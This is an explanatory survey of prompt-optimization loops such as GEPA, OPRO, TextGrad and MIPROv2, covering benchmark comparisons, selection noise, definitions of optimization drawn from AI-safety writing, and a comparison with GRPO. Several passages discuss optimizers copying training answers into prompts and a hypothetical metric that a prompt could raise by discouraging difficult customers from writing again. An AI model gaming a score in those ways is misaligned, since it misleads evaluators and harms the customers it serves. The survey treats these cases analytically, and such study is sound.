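*Simplicity Goes Far* measures how much a loop can achieve with proposal and selection alone. Its control repeatedly picks a few training examples at random, asks a model to write a prompt from them, scores the prompt on a fixed set of 15 to 50 validation tasks, and keeps it if it scores higher than any before it. The model receives no traces, criticism or earlier prompts. On HotpotQA, the model wrote only 20 prompts.

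In the following comparison, GPT-4.1 Mini was both the target and the optimizer model.

| Task | Seed | GEPA | Control | GEPA's rollouts | Control's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.10 | 65.00 | 59.00 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| IFBench | 48.13 | 49.83 | 51.53 | 3,593 | 620 |
| HoVer | 40.33 | 49.67 | 54.67 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| PUPA | 80.81 | 90.10 | 94.09 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 1,839 | 320 |
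| LiveBench mathematics | 55.80 | 64.21 | 59.52 | 1,839 | 620 |
| Average | 50.20 | 61.14 | 61.14 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The control matched GEPA's average with less than half the rollouts and at 32% lower cost. But the averages tied exactly only because each method led on some tasks and those leads happened to cancel out. The control got about four-fifths of GEPA's gain on HotpotQA and less than half on LiveBench. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA led on these two tasks and on AIME, and averaged 62.46 to the control's 62.05.

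The tie also depends on a second attempt at HoVer. The control's first run there used 620 rollouts and scored 45.67, which would have lowered its average to 59.6. The table instead reports a longer run with about as many rollouts as GEPA. A longer run on HotpotQA also raised the control's score, from 59.00 to 63.67, but the table reports the shorter run. Apart from HoVer, the control used between 15% and 38% of GEPA's rollouts, and the experiment did not test how well GEPA would do with so few. Each score comes from a single selected run, so leads of a few points could be chance.

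The same paper applied its control to StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the weights of the model that writes the prompts. Average accuracy on a set of classification tasks was 77.1% without this training and 76.7% with it, and the version without training had about a third of the cost. Training raised scores by 2.3 points on open-ended tasks and 1.8 points on a broad test of knowledge.

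### What detailed feedback adds

The control removes GEPA's trace reading, rewriting and parent selection together, so it can't show which of them produced GEPA's lead on HotpotQA. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) isolated the feedback text in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA to improve an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A report with a wrong answer scored 0. Any other report's score depended on four checks: whether each cited page existed, was relevant and supported the claim, and whether the citations were numbered correctly.

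GEPA's optimizer model normally received the result of each check and a judge's reasons for the weakest citations, but in one variant it received only the overall score. On 120 new tasks, prompts written with detailed feedback raised the average score by 0.075, from 0.682, while prompts written with only the overall score lowered it by 0.021. Each version had just two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that detailed feedback matters when an answer can fail in several ways and the overall score doesn't show how it failed.

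### How luck inflates the winning score

Suppose a loop compares twenty prompts, and each would get 60% of all possible tasks right. On a sample of $n$ validation tasks, some will do better than 60% by luck. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will on average appear to have an accuracy of about

$$0.60 + 1.87\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error of one prompt's score, and the best of twenty scores typically lies 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winner will look about 73% accurate with 50 validation tasks and about 65% accurate with 300. Its accuracy on new tasks will be 60% in both cases.

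Chance can also keep the loop from choosing a better prompt. If one of the twenty prompts had a true accuracy of 65%, the loop would choose it only about 15% of the time with 50 tasks and about 48% with 300.

These figures overstate the problem somewhat because real prompts tend to fail on the same hard tasks. If any two prompts' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the winner on 50 tasks would look about 69% accurate instead of 73%.

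Results from *Simplicity Goes Far* fit this pattern. In one experiment on AIME with Qwen3 8B, the control chose its prompt using 15 randomly selected validation problems. The chosen prompt scored 66.7% on those problems and 55.3% on the test set. When the control used all 45 validation problems, the chosen prompt scored 55.6% on validation and 53.3% on the test set. The larger validation set gave a much more accurate estimate of the prompt's performance but didn't lead to a better prompt. On LiveBench, tripling the number of rollouts raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy.

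A gap between validation and test scores can have other causes. One prompt for IFBench scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on the test, a difference too large for luck alone. Even a prompt chosen at random would score lower on the IFBench test because its requirements are unfamiliar. Comparing the improvement over the seed prompt on each set helps correct for this.

### How much of the gain carries over

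*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) compared validation and test gains on five benchmarks. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini over at most three rounds. Of 19 runs, 17 ended with an edited prompt. These prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation tasks and 5.2 on test tasks, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over.

The average gain differed widely between benchmarks. Ten of the runs used subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and gained an average of 2.9 points in validation and 2.6 on the test. The other seven gained an average of 15.0 points in validation and 8.9 on the test. Twelve runs improved in validation, but three of those each got one fewer question right on the test than before optimization.

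Each run had few candidates, so there was little chance of selecting one that scored well by luck. But GPT-5 read which validation tasks each rewrite had fixed or broken, so it could fit the prompt directly to those tasks.

Mitra and Mahmud also counted the test tasks whose answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The hearsay task below is to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law.

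| Benchmark and target model | Validation gain | Test gain | Fixed | Broken | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 | 38 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 | 42 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 | 49 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 | 49 |
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 | 393 |

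On the hearsay task, each new prompt changed the number of correct answers by only one, but it changed the outcome on 13 or 17 of the 49 questions. A shop that adopted such a prompt to sort its complaints would see almost the same accuracy, but some complaints it used to sort correctly would go to the wrong team. Some outcomes would change even with the same prompt, because a model can answer the same question differently on another run. But when the researchers retested an unchanged prompt on IFBench, only one of the 42 outcomes changed.

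In a small test on the hearsay task, telling GPT-5 which tasks its last rewrite had fixed and which it had broken reduced the average number of training tasks that changed outcome per round from 5.2 to 3.1. Test accuracy fell by more than five points with or without this information.

A separate test showed how misleading a result can be when the optimizer model has access to the test questions. On a set of 64 hearsay questions, the seed prompt got 44 right. Optimization raised this to 47 when it didn't use those questions and to 61 when GPT-5 received them as feedback.

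### An agent's prompt full of answers

Lumer and colleagues designed their main experiment to test whether GEPA was learning useful rules or memorizing answers. They used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing, with no topic in more than one set. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 wrote the prompts.

The winning prompts raised the validation score by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874, and the test score by 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781. In two further runs of the optimizer, validation gains of 0.290 and 0.147 became test gains of 0.130 and 0.112. The prompts therefore improved performance on new inputs in all three runs, but by 0.034 to 0.160 less than the validation scores suggested.

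Nearly half of the winning text consisted of training questions that GPT-5.5 had copied, with their answers and sources, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". This material made up 52% of the planning agent's prompt and 39% of the search agent's.

To test whether the copied answers helped, the researchers ran the winning prompts on the 24 training questions. The score rose by 0.090, about as much as it did on new topics. They concluded that the copied answers did not raise the score, and that the validation score was inflated because they had chosen a winner on 24 tasks using a judge whose scores varied.

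Copied answers had little chance to help in this experiment, though. The agent already got about 92% of the training questions right with the seed prompt, and most of the remaining score depended on its citations. Copied answers might help more on a task where the model often answers incorrectly.

The researchers also removed the copied answers and tested the remaining rules on 100 new tasks. The rules alone gained 0.047 over the seed prompt, while the full prompts gained 0.083. Both the gain from the rules alone and the difference between the two gains could be due to chance, so this test doesn't show how much the copied answers mattered.

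### When a better prompt can help at all

On some tasks, a loop finds nothing that carries over because the prompts it tries all work about equally well. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, give a way to measure this. Suppose a loop tries $N$ prompts on one question, with $M$ attempts for each prompt, and scores every attempt as right or wrong. If prompt $n$ has a true success rate of $p_n$ and the average rate is $\bar p$, the expected variance of the measured scores is

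$$\frac{N-1}{N^2 M}\sum_{n} p_n(1-p_n) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(p_n-\bar p)^2$$

The first term is noise from the model, which can answer the same question differently each time. The second measures real differences between the prompts.

Suppose two prompts get eight attempts each. If their true success rates are 90% and 50%, the noise term is about 0.011 and the real-difference term is 0.040, so the better prompt will usually score higher. If the rates are 72% and 68%, the noise term is about 0.013 and the real-difference term is only 0.0004, so the loop's choice between them would be almost random.

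Gao and colleagues tested 16 prompts written by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The differences between prompts were larger than the noise on IFBench's training tasks but smaller than the noise on AIME. GEPA and a method that trained the prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning both improved performance on IFBench but not on AIME. When the researchers trained on ten AIME problems one at a time, gains were larger on the problems with larger differences between prompts.

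Adding more questions makes average scores less noisy, but it can also shrink the differences between prompts. Suppose one prompt solves an algebra problem in 90% of attempts and a geometry problem in 50%, and another prompt does the reverse. Each prompt is clearly better on one problem, but both average 70%. Gao and colleagues found that this cancellation was strong on AIME. On IFBench, a prompt that helped with one task tended to help with others.

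The proposed remedy, p1, trains only on the questions that best distinguish the prompts from one another. Training on two problems from AIME 2024 raised accuracy from 47.0% to 54.0% on AIME 2025 and from 54.4% to 62.2% on AIME 2026. Training on all 30 AIME 2024 problems gave 47.2% and 54.6%. A different pair of problems gave smaller gains, to 50.1% and 57.2%. When the target was the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair added only about one or two points on these tests.

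Training on fewer questions gave worse results on IFBench. Training on all 64 questions gave 39.5%, against 37.4% for the best 16, 35.4% for one and 35.0% for the base model. Even on AIME, training on a single problem gave little or no benefit. The two-problem result is somewhat surprising, because a prompt that suits two unusual problems need not suit the rest. Gao and colleagues suggest that the clearer signal allowed the prompt-writing model to move further from its starting point, but they leave open when this will work.

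### Which edits help which tasks

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for kinds of wording changes associated with gains or losses. They examined 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 runs, covering 11 benchmarks and five target models. For each kind of change, they compared pairs with and without it, after adjusting for features such as the earlier prompt's length and accuracy.

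Four associations remained after correction for the number of comparisons. The table gives the difference in accuracy gain, in percentage points. The "sequential" tasks require a series of small operations, such as joining the last letters of several words.

| Change to the prompt | Tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| More encouragement to monitor one's reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 |
| More redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential | −6.0 |
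| Added reminders such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 |
| Added requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

The last result is plausible, because a model that keeps its answer short may leave out reasoning it needs. The mathematics result is weaker than it looks. Most of the effect came from MultiArith, a set of easy arithmetic problems, and there was almost none on GSM8K. Average accuracy on the two benchmarks was already 97%, so it had much more room to fall than to rise.

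The result for redundant material is also doubtful. GPT-4o rated how much redundant material each prompt contained, and Gong and Wen checked these ratings against word count. But longer prompts were associated with gains on the sequential tasks, the opposite of what the ratings suggest.

These results do not establish that the wording caused the change in accuracy, because an optimizer may add reminders when a prompt is already performing badly, and it often changes several things at once. MIPROv2 also writes its instructions before the search begins, so consecutive prompts in its logs may be separate candidates rather than revisions of one another. The results are useful mainly as a warning against assuming the same advice helps everywhere.

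### What optimized prompts contain

Instructions about the form of the answer are often enough for a large gain. For IFBench, GPT-5 replaced "Answer the user's request." with instructions to list every constraint, plan an answer that meets them all, and check counts and formats before finishing. This prompt fixed 12 test tasks and broke two. The control in *Simplicity Goes Far* also did well on IFBench with a prompt of 259 tokens, while GEPA's had 1,254. Such instructions carry over well when new tasks have the same kinds of requirements.

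General working habits can also help on tasks that differ from the training examples. The published excerpt of the best p1 prompt contains no mathematics. It tells the model to write out its thoughts unedited, including doubts, dead ends and alternative approaches. The prompt also improved the results of a larger model from the same family. The wrong-label experiment with TextGrad also supports this, since false answers could still lead to useful general advice. But Gong and Wen's results suggest that the best habits vary from task to task.

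Rules about the subject matter have a more mixed record. For the deep-research agent, GEPA added rules to put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the cited page supports it, and cite only pages in the collection. On 200 new tasks, the measures of working links, relevant sources and supported claims each rose by about 0.09. On the hearsay task, GPT-5 wrote a six-step legal procedure that raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96% but added only one correct answer on the test set. A rule can also become too detailed. On PUPA, GEPA's prompt listed exceptions drawn from its training traces and scored four points lower than the control's prompt, which stated one general rule for removing private details.

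Copied answers and examples are the least likely to help with new inputs. The research agent's answer key is the clearest case, but GEPA's prompt for AIME also included advice on line segments of fixed length between two axes, which appears to come from a training problem. With that prompt, the model scored 46.9% on AIME 2025, about the same as the 47.0% baseline.

Mitra and Mahmud found much less copying. Sixteen of their 19 final prompts shared no eight-word sequence with the benchmark data, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a pattern of true-or-false options. This check would miss a paraphrase. The difference in copying may come partly from the meta-prompts. GEPA's includes an instruction for the optimizer model to record specific facts from the examples, while Mitra and Mahmud instructed GPT-5 not to reuse any scenario it had been shown.

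## Whether these loops are optimization in the full sense

OPRO, TextGrad, MIPROv2 and GEPA all use terms from numerical optimization, but some of their gains come from general advice that a language model can write with little guidance from the score. Whether they count as optimization depends on the definition. Under the usual computer science definition, which Flint (2020) gives at the start of *The ground of optimization*, an optimization algorithm is a program that outputs an exact or approximate solution for a given objective and range of options. All four loops fit this definition. Writers on AI safety have proposed stricter definitions, and the loops fit some of these better than others.

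### Measuring selection in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimization by how unlikely the result would have been without it. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome by default. If a fraction $q$ of baseline outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, the optimization power in bits is

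$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

Each extra bit means that half as many baseline outcomes would have done as well.

One sensible baseline for a prompt loop is the unguided proposal, a prompt that the optimizer model writes without seeing any scores or failures. Suppose the shop's loop ends with a prompt that sorts 80% of new complaints correctly. The shop then gets 64 unguided proposals from the same optimizer model, and one of them also reaches 80%. So $q$ is about 1/64, and the loop has exerted about 6 bits of selection. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single success, and its 95% confidence interval is about 3.6 to 11.3 bits.

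The measured amount of optimization depends on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which can describe what happens if nobody acts or if someone takes a standard action. If the baseline were random strings of letters, even the prompt "Sort this complaint." would have many bits of optimization, but the loop contributed none of them.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure ignores the number of trials. In a prompt loop, writing 64 unguided proposals and keeping the best already yields about 6 bits. If the shop's loop needed only 16 proposals to reach 6 bits, choosing the best of 16 would account for about 4 of them and the feedback for the other 2. If it needed 64, the feedback didn't reduce the number of proposals needed.

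The count should use scores on new tasks, because a lucky validation score would add bits that don't reflect a better prompt.

Published results give rough figures for two of the loops. When OPRO's optimizer model wrote 50 prompts at once, none came close to the prompt that the full loop found. This implies, with 95% confidence, that the loop's result is worth at least 4 bits. The loop had made about as many proposals, so selection alone could explain that figure. The 15-point gap in accuracy suggests that reading the scores also helped, but a measure based on rank ignores the size of the gap.

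MIPRO chooses from a fixed list, which limits how much it can optimize. Its 810,000 combinations for HotPotQA allow at most 19.6 bits of selection, and the best of 300 random trials would typically provide about 8. Its surrogate did about as well as random search when only the examples varied, so the surrogate probably added few bits beyond those.

TextGrad's experiments included no unguided proposals for comparison. The generate-and-select control matched GEPA's average score, which suggests that reading traces added little beyond selection on those tasks overall.

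### Recovering from a disturbance

Flint proposes defining an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of targets, and continues to do so after a disturbance. This definition doesn't need a baseline. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through, the program corrects the error and ends with the same answer. Billiard balls don't meet this definition, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

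The target can be a set of outcomes. A tree that loses a branch grows into a different shape, but it still reaches full size. Likewise, two runs of a prompt loop can produce differently worded prompts and both reach the target, if both prompts score well.

The square-root program recalculates its error at every step, but prompt loops often store a score and keep using it. As a result, they handle bad prompts better than they handle inaccurate scores.

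| Loop | A bad prompt arrives as a candidate | A weak prompt gets a lucky score |
|---|---|---|
| OPRO | It falls off the list as better prompts arrive. | It stays on the list and misleads later proposals. |
| TextGrad | Validation rejects it. Without validation, it becomes the current prompt. | It can replace a better prompt. |
| MIPROv2 | The surrogate gives it few further trials. | Trials on new batches tend to correct the score. |
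| GEPA | The test on three tasks usually rejects it. | It can stay on the front and supply parents. |

The results of these loops depend more on the starting prompt than Flint's definition would allow for a strong optimizing system. On the iris task, for example, MIPRO's final score was about 20 points lower when it started from the misspelled seed prompt. Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree, so these loops can still qualify as weak optimizing systems.

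### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that the word "optimization" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and keep the best, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile steering towards its target, gets only one attempt. Each decision affects the result and changes which decisions are available next.

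MIPROv2 is the clearest case of selection, because it has a complete list of options before it starts selecting. OPRO and GEPA also select, but they add new options as they go. TextGrad with validation selects between the current prompt and each rewrite. Without validation, it is closer to control, because every rewrite takes effect and the loop cannot return to an earlier prompt.

Selection and control often occur together. Every test of a prompt uses rollouts, so deciding what to test next is a control problem inside a selection process. Demski's examples include algorithms that model how scores vary across the options, as MIPRO's surrogate does. The finished prompt then guides the target model, which acts as a controller because it can't send a customer five replies and keep the best.

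Demski also notes that when testing takes too many resources, selection becomes impossible and the process has to produce one good option directly. The coding agent of Singh and colleagues works under this condition, since it writes a single prompt from stored traces. It can't learn about behaviour missing from those traces, so the researchers expect repeated search to become more competitive as more rollouts become available.

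### Search for a stated objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower definition, in which an optimizer is a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. In a 2021 interview on the AI-risk podcast AXRP, Hubinger called this approach "very mechanistic". Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on how it works, so good results alone are not enough.

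OPRO, MIPROv2 and GEPA meet the definition as complete programs, because each contains a metric, tries many prompts and uses the metric to choose among them. TextGrad meets it when it uses validation. Without validation, no step compares one prompt's score with another's, so any search would have to happen inside the optimizer model.

Whether the optimizer model searches internally is a separate question. We can't settle it from the quality of the prompts, because the model may write good ones by applying habits from its own training. Hubinger and colleagues similarly describe plants as carrying out behaviour that evolution selected, without pursuing a goal.

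The finished prompt resembles the bottle cap example in "Risks from Learned Optimization". A designer searched for a shape that would hold water in, but the cap doesn't perform any search. However, a prompt could instruct the target model to compare several plans and choose one by some standard. The target model would then be searching too, and its standard might differ from the metric used to select the prompt.

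### No gradient and no guarantee

One argument against calling these loops optimization is that they don't calculate a gradient, and no theorem shows that their rewrites converge on the best prompt. They also depend on what the optimizer model already knows. In experiments by Melcer and colleagues, that knowledge was enough to raise some scores without any training data.

The lack of a gradient is a weak objection to calling these loops optimization, because random search and evolution don't use gradients either. Demski describes natural selection as a powerful form of optimization that works through repeated selection.

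Convergence guarantees depend on conditions even for gradient descent. Flint's example is certain to reach the best answer if the objective is convex, which means roughly that it has the shape of a single bowl. Random search has a guarantee of its own. If each proposal has probability $q$ of being good enough, the chance that $n$ independent proposals all miss is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1/64, the chance that no proposal is good enough is about 37% after 64 proposals and 1% after 300. But if only one proposal in a million is good enough, 300 proposals will almost certainly miss. The calculation also assumes exact scores. A guarantee of eventual success therefore has little practical value for a loop that is limited to a few dozen proposals.

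The optimizer model's prior knowledge is a better objection, but it only affects how much optimization takes place. If the model's unguided proposals are already good, the loop can add little, and the measure in bits is low. The loop can add much more when the task depends on local conventions, such as the shop's rule about goods broken in transit.

### Changing the score

A more useful test is whether changing the metric changes the result. Flint calls a system retargetable if a very small change can give it a new target. Changing a few of a robot's memory cells can make it move a vase to a different place, but no change that small will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. In a prompt loop, the small change would be a new metric.

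Suppose the shop runs its loop once with overall accuracy as the metric and once with the share of billing complaints that reach the billing team. It keeps the models, the seed prompt and the complaints the same, then scores both final prompts on both metrics.

| Metric used in the loop | Overall accuracy | Billing complaints found |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 70% |
| Billing complaints found | 74% | 95% |

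Each prompt does better on the metric that selected it, so the score has influenced the result. If the two prompts did equally well on both metrics, the loop might only be adding advice that helps with any task. The shop would need to repeat each run several times, since two runs with the same metric can also end with different prompts. The metrics must also rank prompts differently, or a loop guided by its score could give the same result for both.

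The shop can run the same test on each half of the loop. To test the proposal step, it would change the scores and feedback that the optimizer model reads and keep the selection rule fixed. To test selection, it would keep the proposals fixed and change only the scores used to choose among them.

| Loop | Does the score affect proposals? | Does the score affect selection? |
|---|---|---|
| OPRO | Yes. Leaving scores out of the list made results worse. | Yes, through the ranked list. |
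| TextGrad | Weakly, in one experiment where false answers did no detectable harm. | Only with validation. |
| MIPROv2 | Very little. Scores only filter the worked examples that the optimizer model reads. | Yes, through the surrogate and validation. |
| GEPA | Probably, since detailed feedback improved the research agent's prompts. | Yes, in the small test, the choice of parent and the final choice. |

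The evidence for GEPA's proposals is indirect, because the research-agent experiment removed the explanations and kept the same overall score.

A loop can be an optimizer even if only its selection step responds to the score. Evolution works this way, because mutations arise whether or not they would be useful. But if neither the proposal step nor the selection step responds to the score, the loop only generates prompts, even if those prompts happen to be good. TextGrad without validation came closest to this in the false-answer experiment.

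### What theory can guarantee

Some recent theory gives guarantees for learning from written feedback, under strong assumptions. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words. Each action has a reward that the agent never sees. The agent works with hypotheses, which are descriptions of the problem detailed enough to determine the reward for every action. For example, a hypothesis might include "This customer wants a refund and no replacement."

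The guarantee rests on three assumptions, and the true hypothesis must also be among those the agent considers:

- Given a hypothesis, the agent can work out the reward for each action.
- The agent has a verifier that gives a penalty when a hypothesis conflicts with the feedback.
- The feedback is unbiased, so that on average no hypothesis gets a lower penalty than the true one.

Their algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that fit the feedback too poorly. If one action is best under every hypothesis that remains, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis. Its regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action, grows no faster than

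$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\,\sqrt{d}$$

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Here $T$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses, and $d$ measures the difficulty of the problem. The average loss per step therefore shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, and halving this bound takes about 16 times as many steps. If the verifier's penalty is a squared error, it takes about four times as many.

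The difficulty $d$ is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which feedback on the earlier actions can still leave the next reward uncertain. It depends heavily on what the feedback contains. Suppose the agent must find a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $S$ options for each step. The last column gives the bound for $L = 5$ and $S = 10$, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback after each attempt | Bound on difficulty | Example |
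|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $S \times L$ | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 |

This supports the idea behind TextGrad and GEPA that an explanation can be far more useful than a score. OPRO's scores are closest to the first row, although an average over many tasks carries more information than a single pass or fail. GEPA's feedback text that lists missing documents is closer to the third row.

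The guarantee doesn't extend to any of the four loops, because none of them keeps track of all the hypotheses that fit the feedback. Asking a model to read the history and act is more like choosing one hypothesis that fits well and ignoring the rest. Xu, Nie and colleagues conjecture that this approach has no general guarantee, since the agent may never try the actions that would show that its hypothesis is wrong. A practical version of HELiX that samples several hypotheses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than this approach at Battleship and Minesweeper. But it also lacks the guarantee, because it relies on the model to produce varied hypotheses and score actions fairly under each one.

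The theory also fits poorly with the finding that false answers make little difference to TextGrad's results. False answers violate the assumption of unbiased feedback, so a learner that worked by eliminating hypotheses should perform worse when given them.

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) proves a narrower result about finding a user's hidden requirements. If a user rejects a film with "I wanted something from the 90s", the paper's algorithm, TRACE, treats the decade as a possible requirement. It then suggests several films from the 1990s and adopts the requirement only if no reply contradicts it. If replies contradict a wrong requirement 30% of the time, it has about a 3% chance of surviving ten independent tests.

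If feedback doesn't help identify the requirements, the number of candidates TRACE has to test grows roughly with $H$, the number of possible requirements. If feedback on a failed test reveals a missing requirement with probability at least $p$, the number of candidates grows with $K/p$, where $K$ is the number of real requirements. With 1,000 possible requirements, five real ones and $p = 1/2$, TRACE would have to test about 10 candidates instead of 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

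In a film-recommendation test, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time with up to 20 suggestions and 86% with up to 60. The prompting methods it was compared with reached at most 42% and 48%.

TRACE separates proposing from testing, which would suit a prompt loop. The shop could test the rule about broken goods on several complaints before adding it to the prompt. But the proof assumes that feedback never contradicts a correct requirement and that TRACE never extracts a false one. A target model sometimes misapplies a correct rule, and TRACE's procedure could reject the rule after a single such error.

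### Whether "training" is the right word

"Training" describes what happens to the system as a whole. The word is misleading if it suggests that the target model has gained a new ability, because deleting the prompt removes everything the loop added. When the program scores each episode alone, the score covers only what happens within that episode. The prompt carries over to later episodes, but its other effects on them, such as a useful note in a customer's file, don't count. Suppose one version of the shop's reply prompt scores 0.8 on first complaints, and another scores 0.7 because it has the model ask for a photograph of the damage. The loop keeps the first version, even though the photograph would make any follow-up complaint easier to settle.

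The choice can reverse if one rollout covers both the first complaint and the follow-up, with the customer's file kept between them. If follow-ups score 0.5 under the first prompt and 0.9 under the second, the averages are 0.65 and 0.80, so the loop keeps the second. It now selects for behaviour across episodes, including behaviour that lowers an early score to raise a later one. In Demski's terms, the target model faces a control problem, because its earlier choices affect how well it can do later. The loop rewards good notes, but also anything else that raises later scores. For example, if the metric averages over the complaints that arrive, a prompt could score higher by discouraging customers with difficult problems from writing again.

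## Prompt optimization compared with reinforcement learning on weights

Like prompt optimization, reinforcement learning on weights learns from scored attempts, but it updates the model's weights instead of its prompt. Comparisons between the two usually use GRPO, which makes a model's better attempts at a task more likely and its worse ones less likely. GRPO uses only the scores, while the prompt optimizer GEPA also uses traces and feedback text.

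### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

Suppose the shop's model has to fill in a refund form for a customer. It tries eight times, and a program gives each attempt a score of 1 or 0. GRPO converts each score into an advantage, which measures how well the attempt did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

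The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful attempts and lowers it for the six failures. In the version that *CARE-3D* (2026) applies to questions about three-dimensional scenes, each token $t$ of attempt $i$ contributes

$$u_{i,t} = \min\big(q_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \tilde q_{i,t}\,A_i\big) - \beta\, d_{i,t}$$

GRPO averages this quantity over the tokens in each attempt and then over the attempts in the group, and changes the weights to increase the average. The ratio $q_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. $\tilde q_{i,t}$ is the same ratio, limited to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt by more than 20% brings no further gain. This limits how much one group can change the model.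 The last term penalizes moving away from a fixed reference model.

Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so if a successful attempt includes a mistaken step, that step becomes more likely too. DSPy's bootstrapped examples have the same weakness.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero. Only the penalty term remains, and it carries no information about the task. *Active-GRPO* (2026) responds to this by adding guidance from reference answers. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes it as a particular problem on tasks where success is rare. A model that succeeds 25% of the time fails all eight attempts about 10% of the time, but at a success rate of 1%, it fails all eight about 92% of the time.

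A prompt optimizer can learn from eight failures if they come with an explanation. Suppose the refund system rejects every form with the message "Dates must be DD/MM/YYYY." The optimizer model can add this rule to the prompt after a single failure, whereas GRPO cannot learn it until the model happens to use the right format. This advantage comes from the message, so OPRO, which passes on only scores, would learn just as little from prompts that all scored zero.

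### GEPA and GRPO on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues compared prompt optimization with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using Qwen3 8B. Each GRPO run had 500 steps, with four tasks per step and 12 attempts at each task, for 24,000 rollouts.

| Task | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
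| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA led GRPO by about six points on average, but more than 90% of that lead came from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, its average lead was 0.65 points. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback text listed the missing documents, while GRPO received only a score.

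*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends separating three possible causes of such a result: the behaviour a method can produce, how efficiently it searches, and what information the feedback contains. The six-task comparison changes all three at once, so GEPA's large leads may come more from its feedback than from its use of prompts.

GRPO did better than GEPA on AIME, with nine more correct answers out of 150, though the test has only 30 different problems. GEPA had matched GRPO's best validation score on all six tasks, including AIME, but its AIME prompt did worse on the test than its validation score suggested. On IFBench, GRPO finished about one point below the untuned model, a difference of about three examples out of 294.

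### What "35 times fewer rollouts" counts

The best-known claim about GEPA is that it needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. This figure comes from IFBench alone and counts GEPA's rollouts only until it found its best prompt.

| What the count covers | GEPA | GRPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, until GEPA found its best prompt | 678 | 24,000 | 35 |
| IFBench, whole run | 3,593 | 24,000 | 6.7 |
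| Average of six tasks, whole run | 3,936 | 24,000 | 6.1 |

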